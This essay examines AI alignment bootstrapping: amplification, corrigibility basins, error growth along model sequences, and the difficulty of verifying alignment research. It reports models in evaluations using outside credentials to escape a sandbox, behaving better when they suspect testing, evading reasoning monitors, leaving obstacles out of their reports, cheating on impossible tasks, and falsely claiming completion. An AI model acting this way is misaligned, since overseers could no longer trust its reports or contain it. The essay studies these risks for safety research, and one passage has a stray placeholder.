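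The remaining candidate is an agent that uses a model to predict what a helpful person would do, then does it. At best, with perfect predictions, it would be exactly as useful as that person. With imperfect predictions, it might be much worse. Christiano adds that predicting a person accurately is itself a superhuman skill. However clever Bob is, Alice may do worse by doing what she thinks he would do than by using her own judgment.

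An agent like Arthur, which does what its overseer would most approve of, avoids part of this problem because the overseer may approve of actions he would never have thought of. But the agent is still limited by what the overseer can judge. Neither limit prevents a system from serving as the first stage, because Leike's minimal viable product doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts.

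In practice, developers mix these methods. They pretrain models to predict human writing, which is a kind of imitation, then train them on what people approve of and on rewards for results.

### Weak and strong alignment

Worley, in *Bootstrapped Alignment* (2021), reaches bootstrapping by ruling out nearly everything else. He starts from Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises it hard enough. The argument goes as follows:

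1. Any optimiser has to choose on the basis of observations, so it optimises something measured, and Goodhart's law applies.
2. People can only slow this down, for example by having a system settle for a good enough option instead of the best one.
3. So any method that achieves alignment by optimising for it will fail under enough pressure.
4. Alignment that lasts must therefore come from something other than optimisation.

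Worley calls alignment by optimisation weak. Examples are debate and methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Strong alignment would come from a system designed to be aligned from the start, perhaps in a mathematically provable way, but nobody knows how to build one. Not building AI at all would also be safe, but he considers it unrealistic. That leaves using a weakly aligned system to work out how to build a strongly aligned one, an option he says he doesn't like.

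He worries most about overshooting. A method meant to produce a modest helper might produce something too capable for weak alignment to hold, and "we probably wouldn't even realize we overshot". A system that is too capable for its training may pass every test its makers know how to set.

The distinction is useful because it changes what counts as an objection. Showing that debate would fail for a superintelligence refutes it as strong alignment, but debate might still be good enough for a first system. Researchers can just as easily make the reverse mistake of thinking that years of improvements to a weak method are bringing them closer to a strong one.

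The argument has a weakness in its last stage. One reader asked whether Worley's strongly aligned AI would also rely on optimisation. He replied that it would, but that the process of designing it would use none, or as little as possible, given that people still have to choose the criteria for what counts as aligned. If a weakly aligned system helps to choose those criteria, its faults may end up in them. Goodhart's law would then affect the strong solution as well, unless people can verify the criteria independently. The reader also doubted that anyone could align an AI without feedback, and Worley agreed that after 20 years people still didn't really know how to start.

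Worley's plan also requires much more of the first system than Christiano's does. In Christiano's plan, the first system only has to help align a slightly more capable one, whereas in Worley's it has to help solve a problem that people have failed to solve for two decades. This raises the lower edge of the window and so narrows it.

### Is a useful imitator already dangerous?

Yudkowsky doubts that a system that imitates people can be both accurate enough to trust and weak enough to be safe. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, he agreed that an exact copy of a decent person would be decent. But he argued that to learn such a copy, with every hidden bad trait excluded, a machine would have to be able to represent something equivalent to an entire human brain. He doesn't see how such a machine could fall short of superintelligence.

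People could then probably build other dangerous systems well before the imitator. They would also have to align the imitator by some other means, because it is the least powerful machine the scheme could use. Yudkowsky asks why people who had such a means wouldn't use it to align a powerful AI directly.

A rougher copy would need a less powerful machine, but its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano whose only flaw was being five IQ points less intelligent. A copy known only to pass for human in conversation may have any bad trait that people can't detect. Yudkowsky also thinks a machine could deceive its makers even if it could only imitate people with an IQ of 90 for a day, well enough for huge numbers of the imitations to work together.

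Christiano had earlier considered training a million varied predictors, comparing their predictions with what people really do, and discarding the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times as much computation. Christiano thought the computation could be reduced, but he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons.

His main answer is that he needs only imitators that do no dangerous optimisation, not exact copies. They would "mess up all over the place" but would not turn against anyone, and amplification would have to make up for their incompetence. So he hopes to ensure that even a much less capable copy is still aligned. This still depends on informed oversight and on finding the rare inputs that make an imitator misbehave.

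Language models have since settled part of the disagreement. They became useful long before anyone had a superintelligence, while they were still poor copies of any particular person, so imitation can be useful without being exact. They are weaker evidence on whether rough copies stay as decent as the people they imitate, particularly since developers train them for reward afterwards.

### Good intentions and good work

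A first system could want exactly what its users want and still cause the bootstrapping to fail. In a 2018 explanation of what he means by alignment, Christiano listed mistakes that an aligned assistant might make. It might buy apples for someone who prefers oranges because it believes the person likes apples, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked that this definition separates motivation from competence. He thought a system that was trying to help would be much less likely to cause human extinction by mistake, though it could still do so by building a bad successor. Wei Dai objected that the division makes problems of competence look less urgent than they are. He argued that an AI that sincerely wants to help might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or persuade them with moral arguments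 that are wrong. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems matter most.

Shah's point is less reassuring in a bootstrapping protocol than in most jobs, because the first system's job is to build its successor. Suppose an honest first system is choosing between two training methods. It tests each resulting model for ten minutes, gives one method 90 points and the other 80, and recommends the first. If that method causes a fault that appears only after three days of continuous work, the recommendation is sincere but wrong, and an audit for deception would not catch the mistake.

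Starting the bootstrapping process therefore requires evidence that the first system is trying to help and that it is good at alignment research. It also helps if the system's confidence in its conclusions matches how reliable they are. A mediocre researcher who admits that a test may be too short is more useful here than a better one who is always confident. If the system also accepts correction, people have a chance to fix the mistakes they notice.

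### Where the models of 2026 stand

The best models of late 2026 are probably in the right capability range for a modest first step, in which people choose the problem and check the result. They are not yet good enough to do the research alone. The upper limit of the range is harder to locate, because much of the evidence comes from tests that the models increasingly recognise as tests.

The evidence that AI models can do useful research work is strong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though people remain in control and mainly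 use the models as research assistants. Staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but people are not very good at estimating such gains. METR's own report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These figures are about making AI more capable, but they are relevant to alignment because experiments in both fields require nearly the same skills, as Cotton-Barratt points out.

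Developers also describe what their models can't do in system cards, the long documents on abilities, tests and risks that they publish with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, four days after METR's report. Its card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes METR's view that the model is unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research. The card also mentions "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology, such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. The same habit would be a problem in an alignment researcher, though a weakness in biology may not carry over to alignment.

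The models are moving through the window quickly. In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it by November.

Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of its pace of progress. Mowshowitz criticises the company for judging that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it, since Anthropic's own estimate was 1.88 times, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July, but agrees that catastrophic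 risk from them was low.

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The rating was "very low" until Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised it, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasoning, arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The report lists as a limitation that both abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is Worley's overshoot.

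In one respect the latest models behave much better. Anthropic put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

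| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and Anthropic concedes that this suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

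OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, raises similar doubts. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, according to OpenAI's card, as quoted by Mowshowitz. This last fault may be the most damaging in a first system, because people would rely on its reports to decide whether the next step is safe.

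The systems closest to being useful alignment researchers are also very good at breaking into computers already, while their research judgment lags behind. GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI defines as either finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 can run such operations entirely on its own. A bounded AI should have nearly the reverse mix of abilities, so the upper edge depends heavily on how well developers contain their models.

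Developers could also start with a weaker model that they understand better. Greenblatt suggested in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025) that the best models people can trust might stay close to that year's level of capability, even as more powerful ones appear. A company in that position would have to start with the older model and accept slower help.

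## Do errors grow or shrink along the sequence?

A sequence can start from a mediocre system if it removes faults faster than it adds them, but a sequence that makes faults worse will ruin even a very good one.

### From one step to many

A crude way to estimate a sequence's chance of success is to treat each step as either succeeding or failing. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. If each step works 95% of the time, ten in a row work with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For all ten to work 99% of the time, each one has to work about 99.9% of the time.

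A real step may not fail outright. The successor may behave well in most situations and badly in a few, and then pass on some of its bad habits when it trains or judges the next system. A simple equation can describe this:

eₙ₊₁ = a × eₙ + b

Here eₙ is the share of situations in which the nth system behaves badly, b is the error that every step adds, however good the overseer is, and a is the factor by which each step multiplies the old errors. Each step halves the old errors if a is 0.5 and increases them by half if a is 1.5. The equation and the figures below are only illustrative. In the figures, the starting error rate and b are both 1%.

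| a | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | settles at 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.7% | settles at 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 6% | rises by a point per step |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 8.1% | 21% | rises faster and faster |

When a is below 1, the error rate settles at b / (1 − a). So a sequence can stay at 2% indefinitely even though every step makes new mistakes, as long as each step also corrects half of the old ones.

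After a single step, though, the best and worst rows of the table differ by only one percentage point. Telling 1.5% from 2.5% takes well over a thousand test cases for each system. Most bootstrapping experiments run one step, so even a very good result is weak evidence about a tenth step.

### Mistakes that multiply, and a vote against them

Christiano had reason to fear that *a* could be far above 1. In ALBA, an overseer calls a fast agent many times, and one mistake among those calls can spoil the overseer's conclusion. Rare mistakes by A¹ could therefore become frequent ones in later agents.

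Suppose B¹ consults A¹ ten times before each decision, and one bad answer is enough to ruin the decision. If 1% of A¹'s answers are bad, about 10% of B¹'s decisions will be bad. If A² then learns to decide as B¹ does, B² will go wrong about 63% of the time, and B³ almost always. An overseer that catches some of the bad answers will slow this growth in errors, but it has to catch about nine in ten to stop it.

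In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy, reliability amplification, in which agents outvote their faulty colleagues:

1. Pick three agents at random from the same source.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of.
4. The group takes the action with the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Suppose 1% of the agents are bad, meaning that they work against the group. Two or more of the three will be bad only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one will be bad nearly 3% of the time, and the vote has to get these cases right. If voting works no better than picking a proposal at random, the bad proposal wins a third of them, and the error rate stays at 1%. If the two good agents always recognise each other's proposals as good, the rate falls to 0.03%.

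Even a perfect vote keeps errors shrinking along the sequence only if they are rare to begin with. Suppose we combine the two procedures, so each round first consults ten times and then takes a vote in which two good agents always win. An initial error rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two, but an initial rate of 1% rises to 2.6%, then 13%, then 86%. The threshold is about 0.35%, so two initial systems that look almost equally good can end up with very different error rates.

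Christiano saw several difficulties with the vote. The good agents have to be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents can't tell which of the others' are good, no vote will get the error rate below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because one malicious superintelligence could talk two well-meaning people into almost anything. Longer tasks are harder still, because a vote on the first move may commit the group to a plan that only one agent understands, and if that agent fails later, the others can't take over. They would have to work out a shared plan first.

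All this discussion leaves less time for the task itself, so voting costs capability. Suppose amplification adds 10 points of ability and makes errors nine times as common, while a vote costs 2 points and reduces errors to a third. Two votes cancel the additional errors and leave a gain of 6 points. But if each vote costs 6 points, the system ends up weaker than it began. Christiano puts the general condition as

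Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

where amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies errors by R′, and the vote takes Δ from capability and divides errors by R. He thought it plausible that real procedures could meet this condition, but by no means certain.

The vote also relies on the agents failing independently. Computer scientists have long made unreliable programs reliable by running them many times and taking the majority answer. If a program is right two-thirds of the time, independently on each run, the majority answer from 101 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand. But if agents get a particular question wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three will get it wrong 78% of the time. One reader raised this objection to Christiano's scheme, and Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. Three copies of one language model are likely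 to be misled by many of the same questions.

### The basin of attraction

Voting is a way to correct a system's errors from outside. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, gives a reason why a system might also help to remove its own errors. He calls an agent corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made and stay in control.

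Most agents that build a successor will want it to share their own preferences. If such an agent has a slightly wrong idea of what people want, its successor inherits the mistake and may add others, so *a* is at least 1. A corrigible agent wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences instead. Even if it doesn't know exactly what those preferences are, it knows that the overseer would like the next system to understand them better. So it helps to correct the mistake, and *a* falls below 1.

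Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a range of imperfect agents would all develop towards what people want. He compares a series of AI systems that design their successors to a walk along the bottom of a ravine. A wrong step there doesn't mean a fall, as it would on a balance beam, because the slopes guide the walker back to the path.

If Christiano is right, ALBA needs less than its two lemmas require. People would only have to show that each agent in the sequence is corrigible enough to stay in the basin, not that it is exactly aligned. A large system's values may drift as people build it out of smaller ones, but the system would keep trying to correct this drift unless it was large enough to destroy corrigibility. Christiano writes that he should have argued for this in his earlier work.

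The argument requires that a system can learn corrigibility without first learning everything people value. Christiano thinks it can, because a machine needs only a rough picture of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them and that they want it to stop when they press the off button. These predictions should be easier for a more capable machine. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) discusses the separate question of whether the full set of human values has a similar basin.

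He also admits that some small changes would push an agent out of the basin, and that developers have to design agents to make such changes unlikely. An agent that has learned to reason corrigibly may stop doing so in unfamiliar situations. Corrigibility cannot protect against that failure, because the agent no longer has it. As with the vote, success then depends on the error starting below some level and staying below it.

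Some optimists point out that a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor can instil good values during that time and afterwards only has to preserve them. This argument is more convincing when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, but it assumes that values acquired early survive the rest of training.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* adapts Christiano's argument to the case where people let AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors. Accepting correction is not enough in this case, because people may be too slow to provide much of it. The systems also need good judgment, particularly about work that nobody can easily check, and each generation needs better judgment than the last. The essay calls the range of systems that would meet these requirements a "Basin of Good Deference".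 Its author is fairly confident that such a basin exists but worries that it may be very hard to get into. Given a good start and a small to moderate lead over competitors, such as a month, the essay tentatively puts the chance that the systems then manage the risks at more than 90%.

That estimate assumes that the first systems do not scheme against their developers, so it covers only part of the danger. Staying in the basin may also take a lot of effort. Keeping each generation trustworthy could take negligible effort, or ten times as much as making it more capable.

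### Why the basin may be narrow

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) accepts that people can improve a corrigible system by finding and fixing its faults, but argues that they will run out of faults they can find long before they have fixed the important ones.

Gillen compares the problem to building a new type of cargo ship with only a lake for testing. The builders can fix every leak and steering problem that shows up on the lake, but the customer wants a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and lake tests can't reproduce those conditions. Shipbuilders deal with this by calculating how strong the waves could be and how fast the steel will rust. He says AI developers have no comparable theory of how training affects behaviour in very different conditions.

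For an AI system, the storm is the situation after it has helped with, say, ten large research projects. By then it has learned a great deal, changed parts of itself with its engineers' approval and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen gives examples from human psychology of faults that might appear only then. People may not notice a desire until they can fulfil it, or they may behave well out of habit, then examine the habit and decide they don't endorse it.

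Gillen argues that a corrigible system might not warn its developers about such faults, because before the change it is mostly guessing about the future, just as they are, and afterwards it may no longer want to warn them. A commenter asked why the system couldn't notice the problem as it begins and report it at once. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expects many such changes to be fast, because a system can revise a belief quickly once it turns its attention to it. The commenter pointed out that people often take years to break habits they no longer endorse, and that believers often lose their religion in stages. Gillen granted that religion was a decent analogy.

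This exchange seems to me to leave the question of speed open, which is awkward because the basin depends on it. [REPLACE]

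## Who can tell whether a step has worked?

Errors shrink along a sequence of systems only if somebody notices and corrects them. Even a system that does its honest best can run the wrong experiment, or draw the wrong conclusion from the right one, and the reviewer may not notice. The company then trains the successor badly but believes the training worked.

The general answer from advocates of bootstrapping is that people can judge research they could not have done. Leike's plan depends on this, since somebody has to pick the best of a million machine-generated ideas. It is plainly true of some work, such as a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but which anyone can check in a minute. Only some alignment research is easier to check than to do.

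### Is judging easier than producing?

Carlsmith sorts research by how evaluators can check it, not by how hard the thinking is. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was a good one and whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof, so they can only think about the work and argue. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

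Code is the closest case to the sudoku. Finding a fault in a program is often easier than writing the program. An engineer who could never have written it can run it on a thousand inputs, and a single wrong output proves that it has a fault. But showing that a program has no faults can be harder than writing it. A thousand right outputs prove much less than one wrong output, as Yudkowsky's example of the Rubik's Cube program shows.

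Experiments are also fairly easy to judge, because other people can repeat them. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are unusually well placed to run them, because they can look inside a model, change it and experiment at the speed of a computer, and they often need less computing power than capability researchers.

A reader of his essay thought this underrated the difficulty. The reader had found two very different figures, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds, for how long certain signalling chemicals in the brain take to be reabsorbed. Repeating the experiments would confirm both results. The reader thinks they differ because one group assumed, without saying so, that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between the cells. Repetition would never expose that assumption, so somebody has to suspect that the experiment measures something other than reabsorption.

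Carlsmith answered that once somebody has the suspicion, experiments can test it. The reader replied that experiments can't settle whether a paper is missing anything important. People can usually check a gap that an AI reviewer points out, but they can't check its claim that nothing important is missing. The reader had already seen language models approve of an analysis that was confused about something essential.

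Carlsmith pointed out that capability researchers have the same problem. A company that asks an AI for a more efficient network design can't tell whether the AI overlooked a better one, and he expects companies to work hard on getting good suggestions because so much money is at stake. He is probably right about the effort, but missing a better design only loses a company some efficiency, while a company that misses a flaw in the argument that a system is safe may not get to try again, as Carlsmith says in the essay.

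Some parts of alignment theory are easier to check than others. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, but not whether the theorem is about the right thing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that a mathematical guarantee of safety still allows a catastrophe if its definition of safety is too narrow. Much alignment theory also isn't formal. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Armstrong all understood ALBA's two lemmas but disagreed about whether to believe them, and no experiment available at the time could have shown who was right.

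Another of Carlsmith's readers said such disagreements last because philosophers usually can't collect evidence that would settle them. The geologists who first saw that continents move could keep collecting evidence until the others were persuaded. In philosophy, the reader said, bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them may rise to positions where they hire others who agree. Carlsmith also thinks people have a poor record of judging conceptual work. Alignment researchers don't even agree on which of their field's existing work is good, so it is hard to tell when an AI's work is as good as that of the best researchers.

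How much this matters depends on when the conceptual work has to happen. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an automated researcher as good as the top human experts without major conceptual advances that they can't test. A reader disagreed, and worried that people would unintentionally keep assigning the hard work to the other stage, whether they were discussing the period before the automated researcher exists or the period after.

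### Choosing what to aim for

The goal itself is harder to check than any of this. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard, and he considers several ways to get them.

People could answer the questions themselves and program the answers into AI. They could learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AI. AI could also learn to do philosophy from people. Other researchers had added that humanity could halt technological progress after developing AI and think for thousands or millions of years, or that corrigible AI systems could keep their users safe until enough of them had worked out the answers. Dai expects something to go wrong with each of these, given competition and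 the difficulty of coordinating.

People who can't tell a good philosophical argument from a merely persuasive one can't reward an AI for producing the good one, which is a problem for a bootstrapping protocol.

Rohin Shah was most hopeful about the corrigible systems. He argued that if people care about getting philosophy right, they can work on it together with such a system, which should be easier than working on it alone. Dai replied that finding out what makes philosophical reasoning good is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI may not help much with it, even as it greatly speeds up technology. Companies may also put less effort into an AI's philosophical ability because market demand is for technical ability.

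Shah thought the gap between technology and philosophy might even narrow, because people are only just capable of philosophy and AI may have more room to improve on them there. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Another participant agreed that philosophy deserves more effort but didn't think a pretty good future depends on great progress in it. Dai granted a significant chance that people would get lucky, but he didn't want to rely on that.

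Dai's argument is stronger at the end of a sequence than at any single step. A successor that tries to help its users and accepts correction doesn't need the right theory of ethics. But at every step someone decides which faults to measure and how to trade one off against another, and no experiment can show that those choices were right. Carlsmith has since written an essay on the subject, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

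### How honest research can mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute describe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* how a protocol could go wrong through mistakes of this kind alone. In their version of the research form, each step ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent has no hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor.

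The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If assessors give each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of being dangerous, about one should turn out to be dangerous.

Following Leike, Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. It is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but people know one when they see it. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and the argument is that a safety assessment can't avoid them:

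1. Researchers can't measure what they care about, because they can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results say about the real system.
2. People judge this badly, and agents that learn from human ratings learn from the bad judgments too.
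3. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they don't notice.
4. Later research might expose the errors, but by then the company may already have deployed a misaligned system.

To illustrate the third stage with invented numbers, suppose 10% of an agent's reports contain an obvious error and another 10% contain a subtle one. Reviewers notice nine in ten of the obvious errors and one in ten of the subtle ones, so they find errors in 10% of the reports. Training then reduces the obvious errors to 1% of reports and the subtle ones to 9%. Reviewers now find errors in only 1.8% of the reports, a more than fivefold improvement, but the true error rate has only halved, from 20% to 10%.

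Human scientists make systematic errors as well. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They abandoned this belief after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, and the error harmed nobody in the meantime. In alignment, researchers could wrongly believe that a dangerous system is safe, and the system could cause harm before they discover the error.

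Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to spot than a person's. An agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. A reviewer could catch that mistake, but might not think to look for the very slight clues from which models can also recognise who wrote a text. Agents also write so much that reviewers will feel pressure to approve work quickly. Once agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure can spread to all the research that uses it. Eventually, the solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

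Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which models were given an impossible coding task as evidence that the problem has begun. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts. These figures show that models pass off bad work as good, but they can't show that errors escape notice, because testers caught every case they counted. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

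Their comparison with human researchers is therefore a prediction, and one consideration against it is that a company can test an AI researcher in ways no human colleague would accept. It can make the AI repeat a project fifty times under different instructions, record everything it does, and put false data in its files to see whether it notices. But these methods also work best where somebody already knows the right answer.

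People currently choose the targets and decide what the results mean, so they do most of the hard judging. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten measurable failures, acknowledge that this success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues' argument becomes stronger as agents take over choosing the measures and writing the assessment.

### Judging the researcher instead

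When people can't evaluate a piece of work, they often evaluate whoever produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be weak evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has hidden, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee hasn't hidden any.

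For AI systems, this means studying how they generalise. Suppose people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They train a system on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three. With an automated workforce, they could repeat this for thousands of kinds of task and look for patterns in where that trust is misplaced.

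The inference from the second level to the third still needs support. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design good new ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict misleading results. And if people can't recognise a good new test, they can't tell whether the model has learned to design one.

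The main alternative is to help people judge the work directly, by splitting a question into easier ones or by having AI systems debate it. Carlsmith doubts that this can always succeed. He imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers who have to evaluate new research in string theory, with debates to listen to and the task cut into small pieces, and he doesn't expect them to manage. (He adds that judging work at the level of top human experts should be much easier than judging superhuman work.)

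Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with splitting up a safety assessment. First, some of the pieces still require judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Second, the pieces are hard to recombine. In a debate, one faulty step can refute a deductive argument, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and it can be badly wrong even if each of them is reasonable.

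Both essays propose similar experiments to test how well such methods work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues also propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to catch them. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people would have time to read.

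These experiments would be very useful because they could show that a method of judging fails before anyone depends on it. If the method succeeds, people still have to assume that alignment questions with no known answer resemble the test questions.

### The previous generation as judge

In April 2025, Google DeepMind suggested that people could keep supplying capable judges by using each aligned generation of AI to judge the next one while they align it. For example, two copies of the new system might point out flaws in each other's answers, and the older system would decide which copy was right. This is a step in the judging form, and the debate makes up for the judge's lesser ability.

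One critic objected that nobody has a fully aligned model to begin with, and that the successor will be at most as well aligned as its judge, and probably less so. In the earlier equation, this would mean that *a* is at least 1, so old errors never shrink. A defender of the proposal replied that the successor could be better or worse aligned than its judge. A more capable model is better at finding inputs on which a system would misbehave, so people can train the next model on a wider range of situations.

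Both can be right, about different faults. A judge can recognise a fault that it has itself. Suppose the judge misbehaves in 2% of situations and the untrained successor in 4%. If the judge recognises three-quarters of the successor's failures and training removes those, the successor ends up at 1%, better than its judge. The successor's rate falls only to 3% if the judge recognises a quarter of them.

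The critic's objection holds for faults that the judge mistakes for good behaviour. The judge will approve of these faults in the successor, which may approve of them in its own successor. To find out whether the judge is making this mistake, a company has to compare the judge's verdicts with evidence from another source.

### When the checks fail together

A second judge helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Whole bodies of research can share a mistake, just as copies of one model can when they vote together.

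Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each conclude the next agent is safe. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they might all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do.

Suppose a safe system would pass all of ten tests, while a dangerous one would have a 50% chance of passing each. Before the tests, the company thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the tests are independent, a dangerous system passes all ten about once in a thousand times, so after ten passes the probability of danger is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous system would pass every test. The probability of danger after ten passes is then about 9%. Passing a hundred more tests based on the same theory would still leave it at about 9%.

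The papers can share an error because the agents that wrote them have the same training, the reviewers have the same biases, or everyone in the field uses the same methods. Shared errors can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

Developers often say they rely on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one layer can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the layers failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. In the second case, a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be safer than all ten.

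To see how far real techniques would fail together, Dung and Mai compared seven of them under seven conditions that could defeat them. Some conditions involve deception or collusion by the systems, and one is that developers won't pay the cost of safety. Three others would matter even if every system were honest:

| Technique | Fails if judging isn't much easier than doing | Fails if capabilities become extreme or jump | Fails if alignment training generalises badly |
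|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from AI ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | No | Unclear | No |

Representation engineering means finding the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and changing that activity. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

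The first three techniques in the table fit most easily into current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques. Dung and Mai find the combination of debate and representation engineering more promising, because together they cover nearly every condition except bad generalisation. But we don't yet know whether debate works in practice, let alone in combination.

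Dung and Mai based this comparison on reasoning about the techniques, not on observed failures, and they call it exploratory. Some of the verdicts are doubtful. In their summary, they write that deception and collusion aren't a problem for iterated amplification, but in their discussion they write that both may be. They also assume that a system trained this way would have no pretraining, unlike the language models that companies would use today.

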